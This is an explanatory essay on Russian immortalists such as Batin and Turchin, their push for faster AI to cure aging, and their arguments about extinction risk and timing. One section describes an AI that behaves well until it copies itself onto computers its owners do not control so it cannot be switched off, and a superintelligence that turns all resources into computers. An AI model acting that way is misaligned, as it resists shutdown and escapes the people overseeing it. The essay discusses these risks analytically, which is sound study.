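# Russian immortalists between the fight against aging and the risks of AI

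## The Russian immortalists and how AI entered their plans

The Russian immortalists are a small circle of activists, at first mostly in Moscow, who believe technology can and should end death from aging, preferably in time for people now alive. Their main organisation for research and advocacy is Science for Life Extension ("the foundation"), a non-profit that the businessman and regional politician Mikhail Batin founded in 2008. Members of the circle have raised money for gerontology, frozen their dead relatives and held street rallies. Some have also written about how humanity might destroy itself, including through artificial intelligence.

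That last interest created a conflict. The immortalists wanted a cure for aging within their own lifetimes and came to expect advanced AI to deliver it, yet some of the same people thought that such an AI could kill everyone. Batin and Turchin (2012), in *Futurology. XXI Century*, set the two outcomes side by side in their subtitle, *Immortality or Global Catastrophe*. They argued for faster AI as a weapon against aging, and they also hoped to move their readers to help prevent a catastrophe. (The publisher gives the year as 2012; others date the book to 2013.)

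Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in all of them. The step from one to the other might be short because, as Public Books' *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?* explains, a machine that surpasses people could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same, and so on. Alignment means making an AI pursue what people want; Russian texts of the period call it "friendliness" (druzhestvennost). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. Russian authors usually write "global risk", which sounds milder in English than they mean it.

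### Fedorov, transhumanism and cryonics

The wish to abolish death has a long history in Russia. Nikolai Fedorov, a devoutly Orthodox librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow, taught that people should turn all their energy to defeating death and then bring back everyone who had ever lived, a project he called the common cause. According to The Nation's *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia*, a review of a book by the anthropologist Anya Bernstein, Fedorov believed that the living owe it to their parents to resurrect them. He expected advancing technology to make this possible by piecing families together from bones and even dust, and he thought the enormous revived population would have to settle in space. Fedorov gave few specifics, but his admirers developed his ideas into Russian cosmism, a school of thought that outlived Soviet censorship.

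People were also thinking about extinction in Fedorov's time. Physicists had begun to predict the "heat death" of the universe, and according to The Nation, Fedorov appealed to people partly because he promised to overcome the death of the person, of humankind and of the planet together. In his scheme these goals never compete, because the same work achieves all of them. It did not prepare his later followers for a technology that might save individuals from death but also wipe out humanity.

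Today's activists owe Fedorov to varying degrees. In the interview *Building Support for the War Against Aging*, Batin credits him with the idea that ordinary people can achieve anything if they unite, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin* describes Turchin as drawing on him for a plan for technological resurrection. But Fedorov's modern followers are religious, and several leading immortalists are firm atheists. The two camps constantly talk and quarrel because "they have no one else to talk to," Bernstein told Kuchinov in *Anya Bernstein*, an interview for the magazine *Sreda*.

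The atheists mostly call themselves transhumanists, meaning people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Danila Medvedev, a financial analyst with a doctorate in the subject, did much of the early work to bring the idea to Russia. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Danila Medvedev*, he put a Russian version of the Transhumanism FAQ online in 2002, when a search for "transhumanism" in Russian returned three results, all irrelevant. A year later he published the first Russian translation of Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality*, the book that launched cryonics. He co-founded the Russian Transhumanist Movement in 2004 and left his finance job for activism.

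Cryonics is the practice of storing a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival. In 2005 (2006 according to The Nation), Medvedev and others from the movement founded KrioRus, the first cryonics company outside the United States. Its nine founders, by the count in EPFL's *KrioRus*, wanted places for themselves and their relatives. The company's director, Valeria Pride, also known as Valeria Udalova, froze her mother and her dog in 2008. She said in The Moscow Times' *Brain Freeze Russian Firm Offers Path to Immortality for a Fee* (2020) that humankind would probably learn to revive the dead but that nobody could guarantee it. Russians then paid $36,000 for a whole body and $15,000 for a brain. At the country's average salary of $760 a month, a whole body cost almost four years' pay.

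Bernstein thinks Russian cryonics differs in spirit from the American kind. She had read that American cryonicists describe it in terms of investment and insurance. The Russians told her that the state should preserve everyone, just as it provides medical insurance, and that they had set up a company only because conditions were poor. The Nation questions part of this contrast, since Americans have also frozen many parents. The founders of KrioRus always intended to do more than freeze people. Fight Aging!'s *A Discussion with the KrioRus Founders* (2016) includes a report that calls the company the "opening salvo" of a much larger campaign for immortality.

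### The foundation and its programme

Batin came to the fight against aging through local politics. In *Mikhail Batin’s Crusade Against Aging*, an interview he gave at fifty, he recalls training as a social worker and heading the social policy committee of the regional parliament in Kostroma, northeast of Moscow. He decided that however well such work went, everyone it helped would still sicken and die, which made aging "like an arch-problem". From the start he pursued a political remedy through rallies, petitions and pressure for public money. He also wrote *Лекарства от старости* ("Cures for Aging"), a popular book of "arguments for scientific immortalism". Its cover text appeals to national alarm with the figure that Russian men were living to 58 on average.

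The foundation's first large undertaking was a research programme called Science Against Aging, and it assembled a working group for this in October 2008. Fight Aging!'s *Science Against Aging* (2009) quotes the plan at length. Its drafters thought that science could solve aging "in the next few decades" for about $30 billion, and that coordinating the research might bring the date forward by tens of years, saving millions of lives. They wanted to link projects in biophysics, biochemistry, pharmacology, genomics, cryobiology and immunology. The quoted passages do not mention AI; the closest they come is including mathematical modeling in a list of useful new technologies.

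The foundation had very little money. Longevity Science Blog's *News from the 'Science for Life Extension' Foundation* (2009) translates the foundation's report of a charity evening at a Moscow café that April. Batin told the guests that the first phase of the programme would take ten million roubles (roughly $300,000 at the time) to complete. The foundation had three million of its own and was asking investors for the rest. It could point them to serious scientists, including the biologists Vladimir Skulachev and Alexei Olovnikov. Medvedev worked at the foundation in 2008 and 2009 as vice-president and chief planning officer.

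A reader complained in a comment on the blog's post that the foundation was ignoring the early deaths of Russian men. Another replied that "you can't fight for two causes at once."

Two ideas from longevity research explain why middle-aged people thought any of this could come in time for them. One is the geroprotector, a drug meant to slow aging. Metformin, a common diabetes medicine, would be one if trials confirm the effect. The other is longevity escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by more than a year each year. Take a woman of seventy who can expect fifteen more years. If medicine adds more than a year to her life expectancy while she lives through one, she ends the year with more than fifteen left. On this view she does not need a finished cure as long as she lives until progress reaches that speed, and a drug that gives her five more years might make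 that possible. Aubrey de Grey, the British gerontologist who did most to popularise the idea, lectured in Moscow in early 2009 on a trip that Batin's campaign made possible.

Anastasia Egorova, a vice-president of the foundation, became Batin's partner in its successor project, Open Longevity. Batin dates it to 2020, but Live Forever Club's *Open Longevity* listed the two as its founders in May 2019, so it must be older. Fight Aging!'s *Mikhail Batin and the Open Longevity Project* describes the original plan, which was to run public human trials of treatments that may slow aging, starting with existing drugs. Open Longevity later built Open Genes, a database of genes linked to aging, and organised monthly street events where volunteers ask strangers how long they want to live. Batin moved to Los Angeles after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

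### How writing on AI risk reached the group

Alexey Turchin, who studied physics and art history at Moscow State University, joined the transhumanist movement in 2007 and made himself its specialist in the end of the world. Lifeboat Foundation's *Alexei Valerievich Turchin* credits him with all the Russian translations on the foundation's site. The foundation is an American non-profit concerned with existential risks. The two most relevant texts he translated are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford. In a long essay on AI as a factor in global risk, Yudkowsky warned that an AI able to improve itself might surpass its makers, who would therefore have to get its goals right beforehand. Bostrom's paper named existential risks and classified them. Turchin also translated a paper on the errors people make in judging such risks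 and a primer on the doomsday argument, which tries to estimate humanity's remaining time from the number of people born so far.

These writings came from within transhumanism. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and by 2001, according to *The Misfit Prodigy*, he was writing that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might interfere with humanity's rise to a transhuman future. Extinction appalled him partly because of how good that future could be. A Moscow transhumanist could accept all of this without giving up hope of defeating aging. Medvedev already knew Bostrom's work, having published a criticism in 2003 of his argument that we may be living in a simulation. From 2005 to 2010 Medvedev headed the Russian chapter of the association, which by then had renamed itself Humanity+. So Turchin's translations reached people who already saw Bostrom as a fellow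 transhumanist.

Turchin soon wrote his own book, *Structure of the Global Catastrophe*, on the risks of human extinction in the twenty-first century. Bostrom (2008) contributed a short piece to it, *Parenthetical word*. One of the book's two named editors is "V. Prajd", apparently Valeria Pride of KrioRus. If so, the head of a cryonics company helped publish the book in the same year that Batin started his foundation, two years before Turchin went to work there.

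Turchin's best-known argument from this period concerns SETI, the search for radio signals from other civilisations. He thought listening for messages was much more dangerous than sending them, which is what most people who worry about aliens fear. If a self-improving AI can exist as an ordinary computer program, a distant civilisation can broadcast one. The signal would start with simple video and lessons in its language, followed by a promise of great benefits if the receivers built the right computer and ran the code. Naive receivers would do this, and the AI would then eliminate them. The scenario is far-fetched and requires several things to be true at once, including that a hostile civilisation exists. But its victims die because they switched on a powerful AI for the benefits it offered, and that worry applies equally to an AI built on Earth by people who want to be cured.

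Turchin joined the foundation's staff in 2010. He later started Digital Immortality Now, a project that, according to Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin*, collects data about a person "for the future return of this person to life". A future AI could use these records to reconstruct the person. This would need an AI far more advanced than any that existed then, so Turchin, a specialist in extinction, had a plan for outliving death that depended on the technology he was warning about.

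### Who held these views

Bernstein is the main outside source on how the wider circle thought. She first met the KrioRus people in the summer of 2013, did a year and a half of fieldwork among transhumanists, and published *The Future of Immortality* in 2019. Alaina Lemon, a fellow anthropologist, praises Bernstein for connecting the struggle against personal death to broader anxieties about global extinction. Those anxieties do appear in the book. For example, Pavel Luksha, who wanted to link human brains into a single network, told her that humanity would either break through to a new state or die out. But she does not count Luksha as an immortalist, and he worried that the world would not change fast enough.

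The transhumanists she lived among were much calmer, judging by what she told Kuchinov. They assumed there would always be electricity, servers to hold their digitised minds and somebody to pour the liquid nitrogen. "They have no critical conception of the idea of stability," she said. When she asked about the future, they answered that without their work everyone would be dead within a hundred years, so they had to avoid dying first and could think afterwards. She sees some logic in this but calls it partly naive. Medvedev showed the same attitude when he told RFE/RL that the storage vats at KrioRus were disaster-proof because they use no electricity, though he also said they need a fresh delivery of liquid nitrogen every three weeks.

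Against this background, Turchin looks like an exception. Bernstein reports that around 2017 Batin and Turchin argued that capitalism could never deliver immortality, because drug companies competing over treatments would end up chasing grants and laundering money. But she heard much less about what might go wrong once somebody had a cure.

The foundation's own statements had little to do with AI, and the warnings about it came out under the names of individuals. Live Forever Club's *Science for Life Extension Foundation* reproduces the foundation's mission as of 2019: more money for regenerative medicine, gerontology, genetics, neuroscience and systems biology, and a public that demands a cure for aging. *Futurology* is an intermediate case, because the foundation's chairman co-wrote it and, according to IEET's *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?*, his co-author was writing a book on futurology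 as part of his job there. None of this shows whether Skulachev or the other scientists at the 2009 charity evening had thought about superintelligence, or what they thought of it.

The movement is small by any count. A 2012 rally for radical life extension in Moscow, which Bernstein describes at the start of her book, drew a few dozen people, some of them followers of Fedorov. RationalWiki's *Russian Transhumanist Movement*, an anonymous and unfriendly source, guesses at no more than a hundred active participants in the city. Far fewer wrote about AI. Turchin did so constantly, Batin was his co-author, and a handful of others collaborated on papers between 2017 and 2019. Medvedev and Egorova helped to build the organisations, but the case for caution about AI is very largely Turchin's work.

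## Why the fight against aging called for faster AI

Turchin wrote most of the circle's warnings about AI, but he also helped to make its case for building AI quickly. The case appears in *Futurology*, and Batin, Turchin and colleagues (2017) worked out its medical side in *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, a journal article on what each stage of AI might do for human lifespan. Their co-authors included people at IBM's Watson division and at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Reduced to its premises, the argument runs:

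1. Death from aging is a great harm.
2. Superintelligence would put an end to it.
3. Work done now brings superintelligence sooner.
4. Each year of delay therefore costs lives.
5. Delay does not buy enough safety to make up for those lives.

Anyone who accepts all of this should want superintelligence as soon as possible.

### The harm that aging does

Batin and colleagues begin by noting that heart disease, stroke, cancer, chronic lung disease and Alzheimer's disease together caused about 60 percent of American deaths, and that the chance of getting them rises exponentially with age. More than three quarters of the dead were 65 or older. A cure for a rare disease, or for late-stage cancer, would therefore add little to average life expectancy. An 80-year-old who escapes one of these illnesses can expect another soon, whereas slowing aging would delay all of them.

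Batin and colleagues also estimate how long people would live without aging. An American ten-year-old girl has a 0.000084 chance of dying within a year, or less than one in ten thousand. If people kept that annual risk all their lives, they calculate, the average lifespan would be 5,925 years instead of 81. Their figure is too low, and correcting it strengthens their case. With a constant annual risk, the average lifespan is one divided by that risk, or about 11,900 years.

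The argument for faster AI requires only that a healthy woman of eighty would be better off alive at ninety, and few people would deny this about anyone they know. It does not depend on endless life, which may lose its point, as people have long objected.

The size of the harm is harder to settle. Someone who dies at eighty today loses perhaps ten years, far less than a child who dies. Immortalists count the loss in centuries, but that is correct only if a cure for aging was coming. So even the first premise depends heavily on whether AI could end aging.

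### What AI would have to do, and what it has done

Batin and colleagues expected the end of aging to come in stages. Narrow AI, meaning programs that beat people at one task, would search for geroprotectors and for biomarkers of aging, measurements that show how far a body has aged. AGI would give everyone a robot physician and produce "artificial scientists" that form hypotheses, organise experiments and publish the results with less and less human help. Superintelligence would finish the work. It might design cell-sized robots that copy themselves and replace most of a person's cells within hours or weeks, leaving a body that constantly repairs itself, or it might move people's minds onto computers.

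They offer little evidence for this last stage. They write that superintelligence is "by definition unpredictable" and then report predictions about it from futurists including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil. They add that a superintelligence might solve in moments a problem on the scale of modern aeronautics, which took people decades. They assume that aging is a technical problem, so a mind much better than ours at technical problems would solve it. That is plausible, but intelligence alone is not enough to produce a cure.

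Someone also has to find out how the body works, and the same article gives examples of how hard this is. In 2012 a Stanford group built a computer model of a mycoplasma, a bacterium with only 525 genes. The geneticist Craig Venter, who was working with the same organism in 2015, acknowledged that nobody knew what about 90 of the genes did. He then created a living bacterium with 473 genes, 149 of which nobody fully understood. Biologists have long known how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* connect, but in 2017 nobody could correctly simulate the worm's behaviour. A human cell has up to 40 times as many genes as the mycoplasma. A better mind might learn more from each experiment, but somebody still has to run it, and an experiment that measures aging directly takes about as long as aging does.

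Batin and colleagues write that studies that follow people through life take decades, while "people are dying now, during our lifetime." Their solution is to use biomarkers. If a blood test could show within a year that a drug had slowed aging, researchers would not have to wait for the participants to die. They write that a good biomarker should have a causal link to death, which rules out grey hair, since people can dye their hair without living any longer. It should also be reversible, so that it improves when the body does.

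AI has made progress on biomarkers of aging. *Deep learning and generative artificial intelligence in aging research* (Wilczok, 2025), a review of 125 studies published between 2016 and 2024, lists 25 "deep aging clocks", neural networks that estimate a person's age from blood, DNA, scans or photographs. The first, from 2016, used blood tests and was off by 5.5 years on average. A 2024 clock that reads chemical marks on DNA is off by 2.8 years, and a 2018 clock that uses photographs of faces is accurate to within two years. Other networks examine cells under a microscope and recognise, with up to 95 percent accuracy, senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and build up with age. Researchers used one such system to pick out four promising compounds, including terreic acid, which nobody had previously reported to kill senescent cells.

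But a drug trial needs a clock whose reading predicts illness and death and changes with treatment, and a small average error doesn't guarantee either. Most of these clocks are trained to estimate how many years a person has lived. A clock that did this perfectly would be useless in a trial, because it would give the same reading for a patient whose aging a drug had halved as for a patient of the same age on a placebo. Some clocks come closer to what trials need. The results of one that uses retinal scans correlate with deaths from heart disease, from various cancers and from all causes, and Wilczok reports that consortiums in the United States and China are working out how to test whether biomarkers respond to treatment. Until researchers have a biomarker they trust for this, they have to wait and count illnesses and deaths.

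AI also speeds up the search for drugs. Wilczok describes GENTRL, a system that designs small molecules with chosen properties. Researchers used it to find inhibitors of fibrosis, a kind of scarring common in old age. Faster discovery produces more candidates, and every candidate needs testing. Batin and colleagues point out that ten geroprotectors can be combined in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million, even at a single dose of each. They hoped a neural network could pick out the promising combinations much as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, picks promising moves. But AlphaGo learned from an enormous number of games, and nobody has data from a comparable number of lifelong drug experiments on mice. Batin and colleagues report that an attempt to raise money to test one combination on mice had failed.

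If a drug takes three years to find and ten to test, an AI that finds it in an afternoon reduces the total from thirteen years to ten. AI would have to shorten the testing as well to save more time. Batin and colleagues suggested that wearable devices and household robots could do this by collecting trial data at home. Trials could then cost much less than the hundreds of millions of dollars they estimated for some current ones. Cheaper data would help, but slow diseases would still take just as long to develop.

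Medicine has also been slow to adopt AI that works. In 1979 a rule-based program could already diagnose better than doctors, according to the same article, but nearly four decades later most medical software still followed rules as simple as sounding an alarm at a certain heart rate. Batin and colleagues blame a shortage of labelled data, regulation, and disputes over who bears the risk and who pays. A superintelligence may well cure aging, but ordinary patients could wait years after its arrival for a treatment, so people who plan to live until then need to allow for that delay.

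### Who lives to see it

In *Futurology*, Batin and Turchin advised readers to stay alive until about 2050. A man who was forty when the book came out would be 78 by then. That is slightly below the average American lifespan but twenty years above the average Batin had quoted for Russian men.

They expected the decisive choice between immortality and catastrophe much earlier, between 2017 and 2020, and listed fourteen hopeful signs. Neither outcome occurred in those years. The strongest point in the forecast's favor is that an important advance in AI did come in that period, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. One could also argue that people may make a decisive choice long before they see its results, but then no event in those years could have counted against the prediction. By August 2017 the two men were themselves writing that AGI might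 be decades away.

They and their co-authors considered two scenarios that year. If AGI arrives within two decades, by about 2037, most people now living will be able to use it to extend their lives almost indefinitely. If it arrives only by the end of the century, most of them will benefit only after "a huge effort" to use every treatment that becomes available in the meantime. A baby born in 2017 will be 83 in 2100, a little older than the average lifespan the article gives, and everyone who was already an adult will be over a hundred. Almost all the article's first readers could therefore hope to be alive in 2037 but would need a medical breakthrough to live until 2100. So a delay of a few decades matters much more to an immortalist than to someone who cares only that a cure comes eventually.

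In 2017, Batin and colleagues wrote that nobody could rely on AGI arriving by 2037, and most of their article is about what to do if it comes late. They cited a survey in which AI researchers expected AI to master human language around 2026 and gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2062. Language models have since met the first forecast, and AGI by 2037 now looks much more likely than it did then. The group also thought that narrow AI might bring people to longevity escape velocity before superintelligence arrived. So they partly wanted AI to speed up medical research, which someone could support without wanting faster AGI.

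Their own efforts probably could not have brought AGI any closer. AI startups raised $5 billion in 2016, and Google, Facebook, IBM, Intel and Microsoft had all started biomedical projects. The foundation's few million roubles were negligible by comparison. Batin and colleagues did have one argument for their influence, which is that healthcare is the largest potential source of money for AI because people want much better health than they can get. A public that demanded a cure for aging might therefore pay for a good deal of AI. But enthusiasm can also backfire. They describe health startups that exaggerate to attract investors and vanish within a few years, and the "AI winters", when funding dried up because breakthroughs had not come.

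The foundation is too small to speed up or delay AGI by even a month, so it cannot make AI safer by holding back either. The argument matters mainly as advice to companies and governments, which can change the timing in either direction.

### Two rates of doubling

Batin and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to think that AI could outpace aging. They wrote that achievements in AI were doubling every year in areas such as speech recognition, image recognition and conversation, while a person's risk of death doubles only about every seven years. The faster growth in AI could therefore offset the slower growth in risk. They cautioned that medicine is slow to adopt AI and that progress in AI might level off.

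If a woman's hazard of death doubles every seven years, each year of aging multiplies it by the seventh root of two, or about 1.10. To keep her risk level, medicine has to cut the hazard at every age by about 9.4 percent a year. At exactly that pace, her remaining life expectancy stays the same from one birthday to the next. If medicine improves any faster, she has reached escape velocity.

AI's rapid improvement does not mean that it can cut death rates by the required 9.4 percent a year. If AI doubles in performance every year, it becomes 128 times better in seven years, by whatever measure is used. Medicine has to halve death rates over the same period. The comparison therefore works only if a 128-fold improvement in AI is enough to halve death rates, and nobody has shown how a doubling in speech recognition performance would affect an eighty-year-old patient.

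They guess that a drug that slows aging in mice would add perhaps 5 percent to a human life, or about four years. Most such drugs add 10 to 15 percent to a mouse's life. If the drug works by setting a patient's risk of dying back four years, that risk returns to its starting level four years later. The patient would need another equally effective drug every four years to keep the risk from rising above that level.

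The nine years since 2017 are long enough for a rough test of the comparison. By the article's rule, AI should now be about 500 times better. Over those years, aging alone has multiplied a typical older person's yearly risk of death by about 2.4. Death rates at each age would have had to fall by 59 percent to cancel that increase. AI has advanced enormously, but no country's death rates have fallen nearly that much. The comparison has so far failed on the medical side, most likely because of the delay that Batin and colleagues warned about.

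After such a delay, death rates might still drop steeply if treatments that AI helped to find in the 2020s reach patients in the late 2030s. But that would save only people who were still alive, and the comparison of the two rates was meant to show that people already growing old could live long enough to benefit.

### The figure of 100,000 lives a day

Batin and colleagues also write that each day of delay in reaching a superintelligence that could reverse aging means 100,000 more deaths. They attribute this number to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), but it does not appear there. Bostrom counts people who will never exist because humanity settles space later than it could have, at least ten trillion for every second of delay. He concludes that anyone who wants to maximise the number of future lives should put safety far ahead of speed.

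The figure of 100,000 a day is nonetheless about right as an estimate of deaths from aging. It comes to 36.5 million a year, out of roughly 60 million deaths from all causes.

The figure is less reliable as a measure of how many deaths a delay would cause. Delaying AI by a day adds a day's deaths only if every later step, from trials to distribution, also happens a day later. If testing or distribution is the bottleneck, an earlier superintelligence saves fewer people than the figure implies. The benefit would not reach everyone at once either. Batin and colleagues acknowledge that people in rich countries, with money and an interest in new treatments, have a better chance of being saved.

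Delay might also save lives by reducing the risk of extinction. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, or 800 days of deaths from aging at 100,000 a day. A two-year delay that made superintelligence even one percentage point less likely to kill everyone would therefore save slightly more living people than aging would kill in that time. So the number of deaths from aging isn't enough to justify speed. The case still depends on its last premise, that delay adds too little safety.

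### Risks that build up and a risk taken once

Near the end of *Futurology*, Batin and Turchin conclude that delay "only lengthens the period of vulnerability" (translated from Russian). They argue that humanity is already in danger and stays in danger for as long as it waits, though they do not deny that AI is dangerous.

Whether they were right depends on the kind of danger. *State vs. step risk*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, uses a distinction from Bostrom to separate state risks, which come from being in a situation, from step risks, which come from moving to a new one. An asteroid strike is a state risk. It is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could. The move to superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Humanity makes that transition once, and the risk does not generally depend on how long it takes.

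Batin and Turchin's reasoning is sound for risks that accumulate. Suppose that nuclear war and similar dangers have a 0.3 percent chance of destroying civilisation each year. The risk is then about 3 percent over ten years and 26 percent over a century. If a well-behaved superintelligence would end these dangers, each year of delay brings another 0.3 percent chance of destruction.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a talk to economists, give the same idea a mathematical form. Let δ be the rate at which humanity runs the risk of catastrophe, and suppose that it depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk over all time, X, is the sum of δ over every year to come, and the chance that civilisation survives forever is e to the power −X. One can also add up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years:

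X = ∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances. Because Ȧ is in the denominator, a higher speed makes the total smaller. Each dangerous level of technology contributes its risk multiplied by the time humanity spends there, so passing through it quickly is safer. If the total is infinite, however, a temporary burst of speed changes nothing. Stopping forever would be the worst choice, because δ would then stay the same and the chance of survival would fall to zero. The formula makes *Futurology*'s claim about delay precise.

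The result changes when the danger comes from the act of developing technology. One of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples is building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. They set the risk rate to Ȧ^ζ · f(A), where f measures how dangerous each discovery is and the exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the risk responds to speed. When one adds this up over levels of technology, one power of Ȧ cancels, which leaves Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is exactly 1, total risk is the same at any pace. If ζ is greater than 1, so that running experiments at the same time is riskier than running them in sequence, faster development increases total risk. There is reason to expect this with AI, because a shorter interval between systems gives researchers less time to learn from one system's faults before they build the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim that haste must then be worse overall,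 because people who expect rapid growth have more to lose and so may take more precautions.

Another of their examples fits the immortalists' situation closely. It assumes that precautions improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. The danger at time t is the level of technology multiplied by 1/(1+t)², a factor that shrinks as precautions improve. If technology grows as (1+t)^k with k below 1, the total risk is finite and civilisation has some chance of lasting forever. If k is above 1, technology grows too fast for the precautions, so the total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

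Batin and Turchin come close to conceding this when they admit in the same book that technology by itself only increases risk. If that is true, safety has to come from elsewhere, such as better alignment research, defences or laws, and the value of a delay depends on how much progress people make on these during it. A pause would only lengthen the period of vulnerability if nobody worked on them, but their conclusion leaves out the possibility that researchers use the pause to learn how to align a superintelligence, which would make the transition safer. Four or five years later, Batin and colleagues left AI safety outside the scope of their article, except for a brief argument that AI built for medicine might be safer than other kinds.

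An example with invented numbers shows the tradeoff between the two kinds of risk. In this example, the transition to superintelligence would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if it happened today, leaving humanity an 80 percent chance of survival. The yearly risk from other causes is still 0.3 percent. If ten years of research would lower the transition risk to 15 percent, waiting would raise the chance of survival to about 82.5 percent, even with ten more years of risk from other causes. If the research would lower it only to 19 percent, waiting would reduce the chance of survival to 78.6 percent. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk by more than the risk from other causes that year.

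The size of the yearly risk therefore matters a great deal. The EA Forum's entry argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because man-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to come from transitions, while natural risks tend to accumulate with time. The inference is loose, because nuclear war is man-made but threatens humanity every year. If the conclusion is right, however, humanity gives up little safety by waiting, and the case for speed has to rest on the people who would die of old age in the meantime. Aging is also a yearly risk, and for an eighty-year-old it is many times larger than the 0.3 percent in the example.

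## Why unsafe AI threatens personal immortality

Someone who wants to live for a thousand years needs a civilisation that lasts at least as long, so immortalists have a selfish reason to fear human extinction. In *Futurology*, Batin and Turchin wrote that personal immortality and the immortality of civilisation are one task on two levels, and that the first requires the second. In *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause*, Turchin, Milova and colleagues (2018) presented the same idea to effective altruists, people who look for the most cost-effective ways to do good. They argued that fighting aging and preventing extinction both aim to prevent death, and that both make sense only if human life has value.

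Personal immortality depends on humanity's survival, because a cure for aging does little for someone who dies in a catastrophe a year after taking it. But calling the two goals one task goes too far, since a civilisation could last a million years while everyone in it died at eighty. The goals can also conflict. A permanent ban on advanced AI might be the safest course for civilisation and still deprive every living immortalist of the chance of a cure.

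### How an obedient machine could kill everyone

An AI could cause the dangers that Batin and Turchin describe without hating anyone. Batin and Turchin start with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose robots obey built-in laws. The first law forbids a robot to harm a person or, by doing nothing, to let a person come to harm. Batin and Turchin object that the laws leave "harm" undefined. The first law therefore protects people only if the robot already understands the word as they do. A surgeon harms a patient in order to help her, and a robot that had to prevent every injury might lock everyone indoors. It is also unclear whether aging counts as harm and, if so, whether the robot should freeze healthy people to stop it.

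Their other example is a machine told to compute pi. The digits of pi never end, so neither does the job, and more hardware produces more digits. A pocket calculator given this task would run until its battery died, but a superintelligence could acquire more hardware and would have a reason to turn power stations, farmland and eventually people into computers.

Batin and Turchin explain why switching off an unsafe AI may fail. The usual reasoning is that a machine cannot do its task while it is off, so almost any task gives it a reason to avoid being stopped. If it understands this, it can behave well until it has copied itself to computers its owners do not control.

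The first of these examples now looks dated, because today's language models handle vague words like "harm" about as well as most people do. The pi example is less dated because the machine in it doesn't misunderstand anything, and a machine can interpret people's meaning correctly and still pursue something else.

### Life expectancy after a cure for aging

The foundation's figures show how much catastrophe would matter to people who no longer aged. If the yearly risk of death, h, stays constant, the chance of being alive after t years is about e^(−ht). Adding up these chances gives a life expectancy of 1/h, or about 11,905 years at the ten-year-old girl's risk of 0.000084. Turchin and colleagues instead repeat the 2017 article's figure of 5,925. The group probably halved 11,905 by mistake, which gives 5,952, and then swapped two digits. The same figure of 5,925 appears in *Multilevel Strategy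 for Personal Immortality* (Turchin, 2019), a guide to living indefinitely.

Suppose there is also a 0.2 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that kills everyone, or about 18 percent over a century. The two hazards add up to 0.002084 per year, and life expectancy falls to 480 years. The table compares this with the present, assuming that everyone who escapes catastrophe today lives to exactly 81.

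| | Aging as now | Aging cured |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy with no risk of catastrophe | 81 years | 11,900 years |
| Life expectancy with a 0.2% yearly risk | about 75 years | 480 years |
| Share of people who die in a catastrophe | 15% | 96% |

The same risk of catastrophe that now shortens life expectancy by six years would shorten it by more than eleven thousand years if aging were cured, and would become the main cause of death. Eliminating every other accident and disease would then raise life expectancy from 480 years to only 500. Halving the risk of catastrophe instead would add about 440 years.

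Turchin advises people who want to live indefinitely to install carbon monoxide detectors, fasten their seat belts and count the "millimorts" (one-in-a-thousand chances of death) they avoid. A 0.2 percent annual risk of catastrophe adds two millimorts a year to everyone's risk of death, about 24 times a ten-year-old's risk from all other causes.

A ten-year-old is an odd model for an adult who has stopped aging, as Turchin partly acknowledges. Children that age have parents watching them, and they don't drive or take drugs. If adults' risk of death from other causes were six times as high, about 0.0005 a year, they would live 2,000 years on average without the risk of catastrophe and 400 years with it, and four in five would still die in a catastrophe. So the conclusion doesn't depend much on the choice of a ten-year-old.

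Better technology would tie personal survival more closely to the survival of civilisation. Batin and colleagues expected artificial bodies to bring the probability of death close to zero. Turchin would go further and move the mind onto a computer, with backup copies in case of accident. A person could then live as long as civilisation does, "which could be billions of years". Almost nothing except the end of civilisation could kill such a person, so protecting one's own life and protecting civilisation would be nearly the same task.

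The table is based on a 0.2 percent risk that never goes away, but much of the danger from AI is a risk that humanity takes once. A single 20 percent chance of extinction would lower the 11,900 years to about 9,500. That is a terrible gamble, but it reduces a person's life expectancy far less than a small risk that lasts forever. Someone whom ordinary medicine had already cured of aging, but who faced the 0.2 percent risk every year, could expect to live 480 years. If a superintelligence would remove that yearly risk but had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone on arrival, accepting it would raise her life expectancy about twentyfold. The same arithmetic can therefore lead immortalists both to fear catastrophe and to want superintelligence soon, at least if waiting cannot make the transition safer.

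### Who has more to lose

Someone who expects to live five more centuries has far more to lose in a catastrophe than someone with ten years left. Turchin and colleagues add that people who live longer are more likely to be alive when a catastrophe comes, so they may take more interest in preventing one. They also think that interest in life extension and interest in preventing catastrophes tend to go together, because risk aversion is a personal trait. But they complain in the same article that many AI safety researchers are in their twenties and ignore aging, which is evidence against this. Bernstein also found little worry about collapse among the transhumanists she lived with.

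They do argue that those researchers should care about aging, because a theory of alignment may take decades and the people working on it will age in the meantime. Yudkowsky was turning 39 in 2018 and Bostrom 45, and the article cites an estimate that physicists do their best work at 48. The argument is modest, since younger researchers can take over, but it gives people who fear AI a practical reason to support research on aging.

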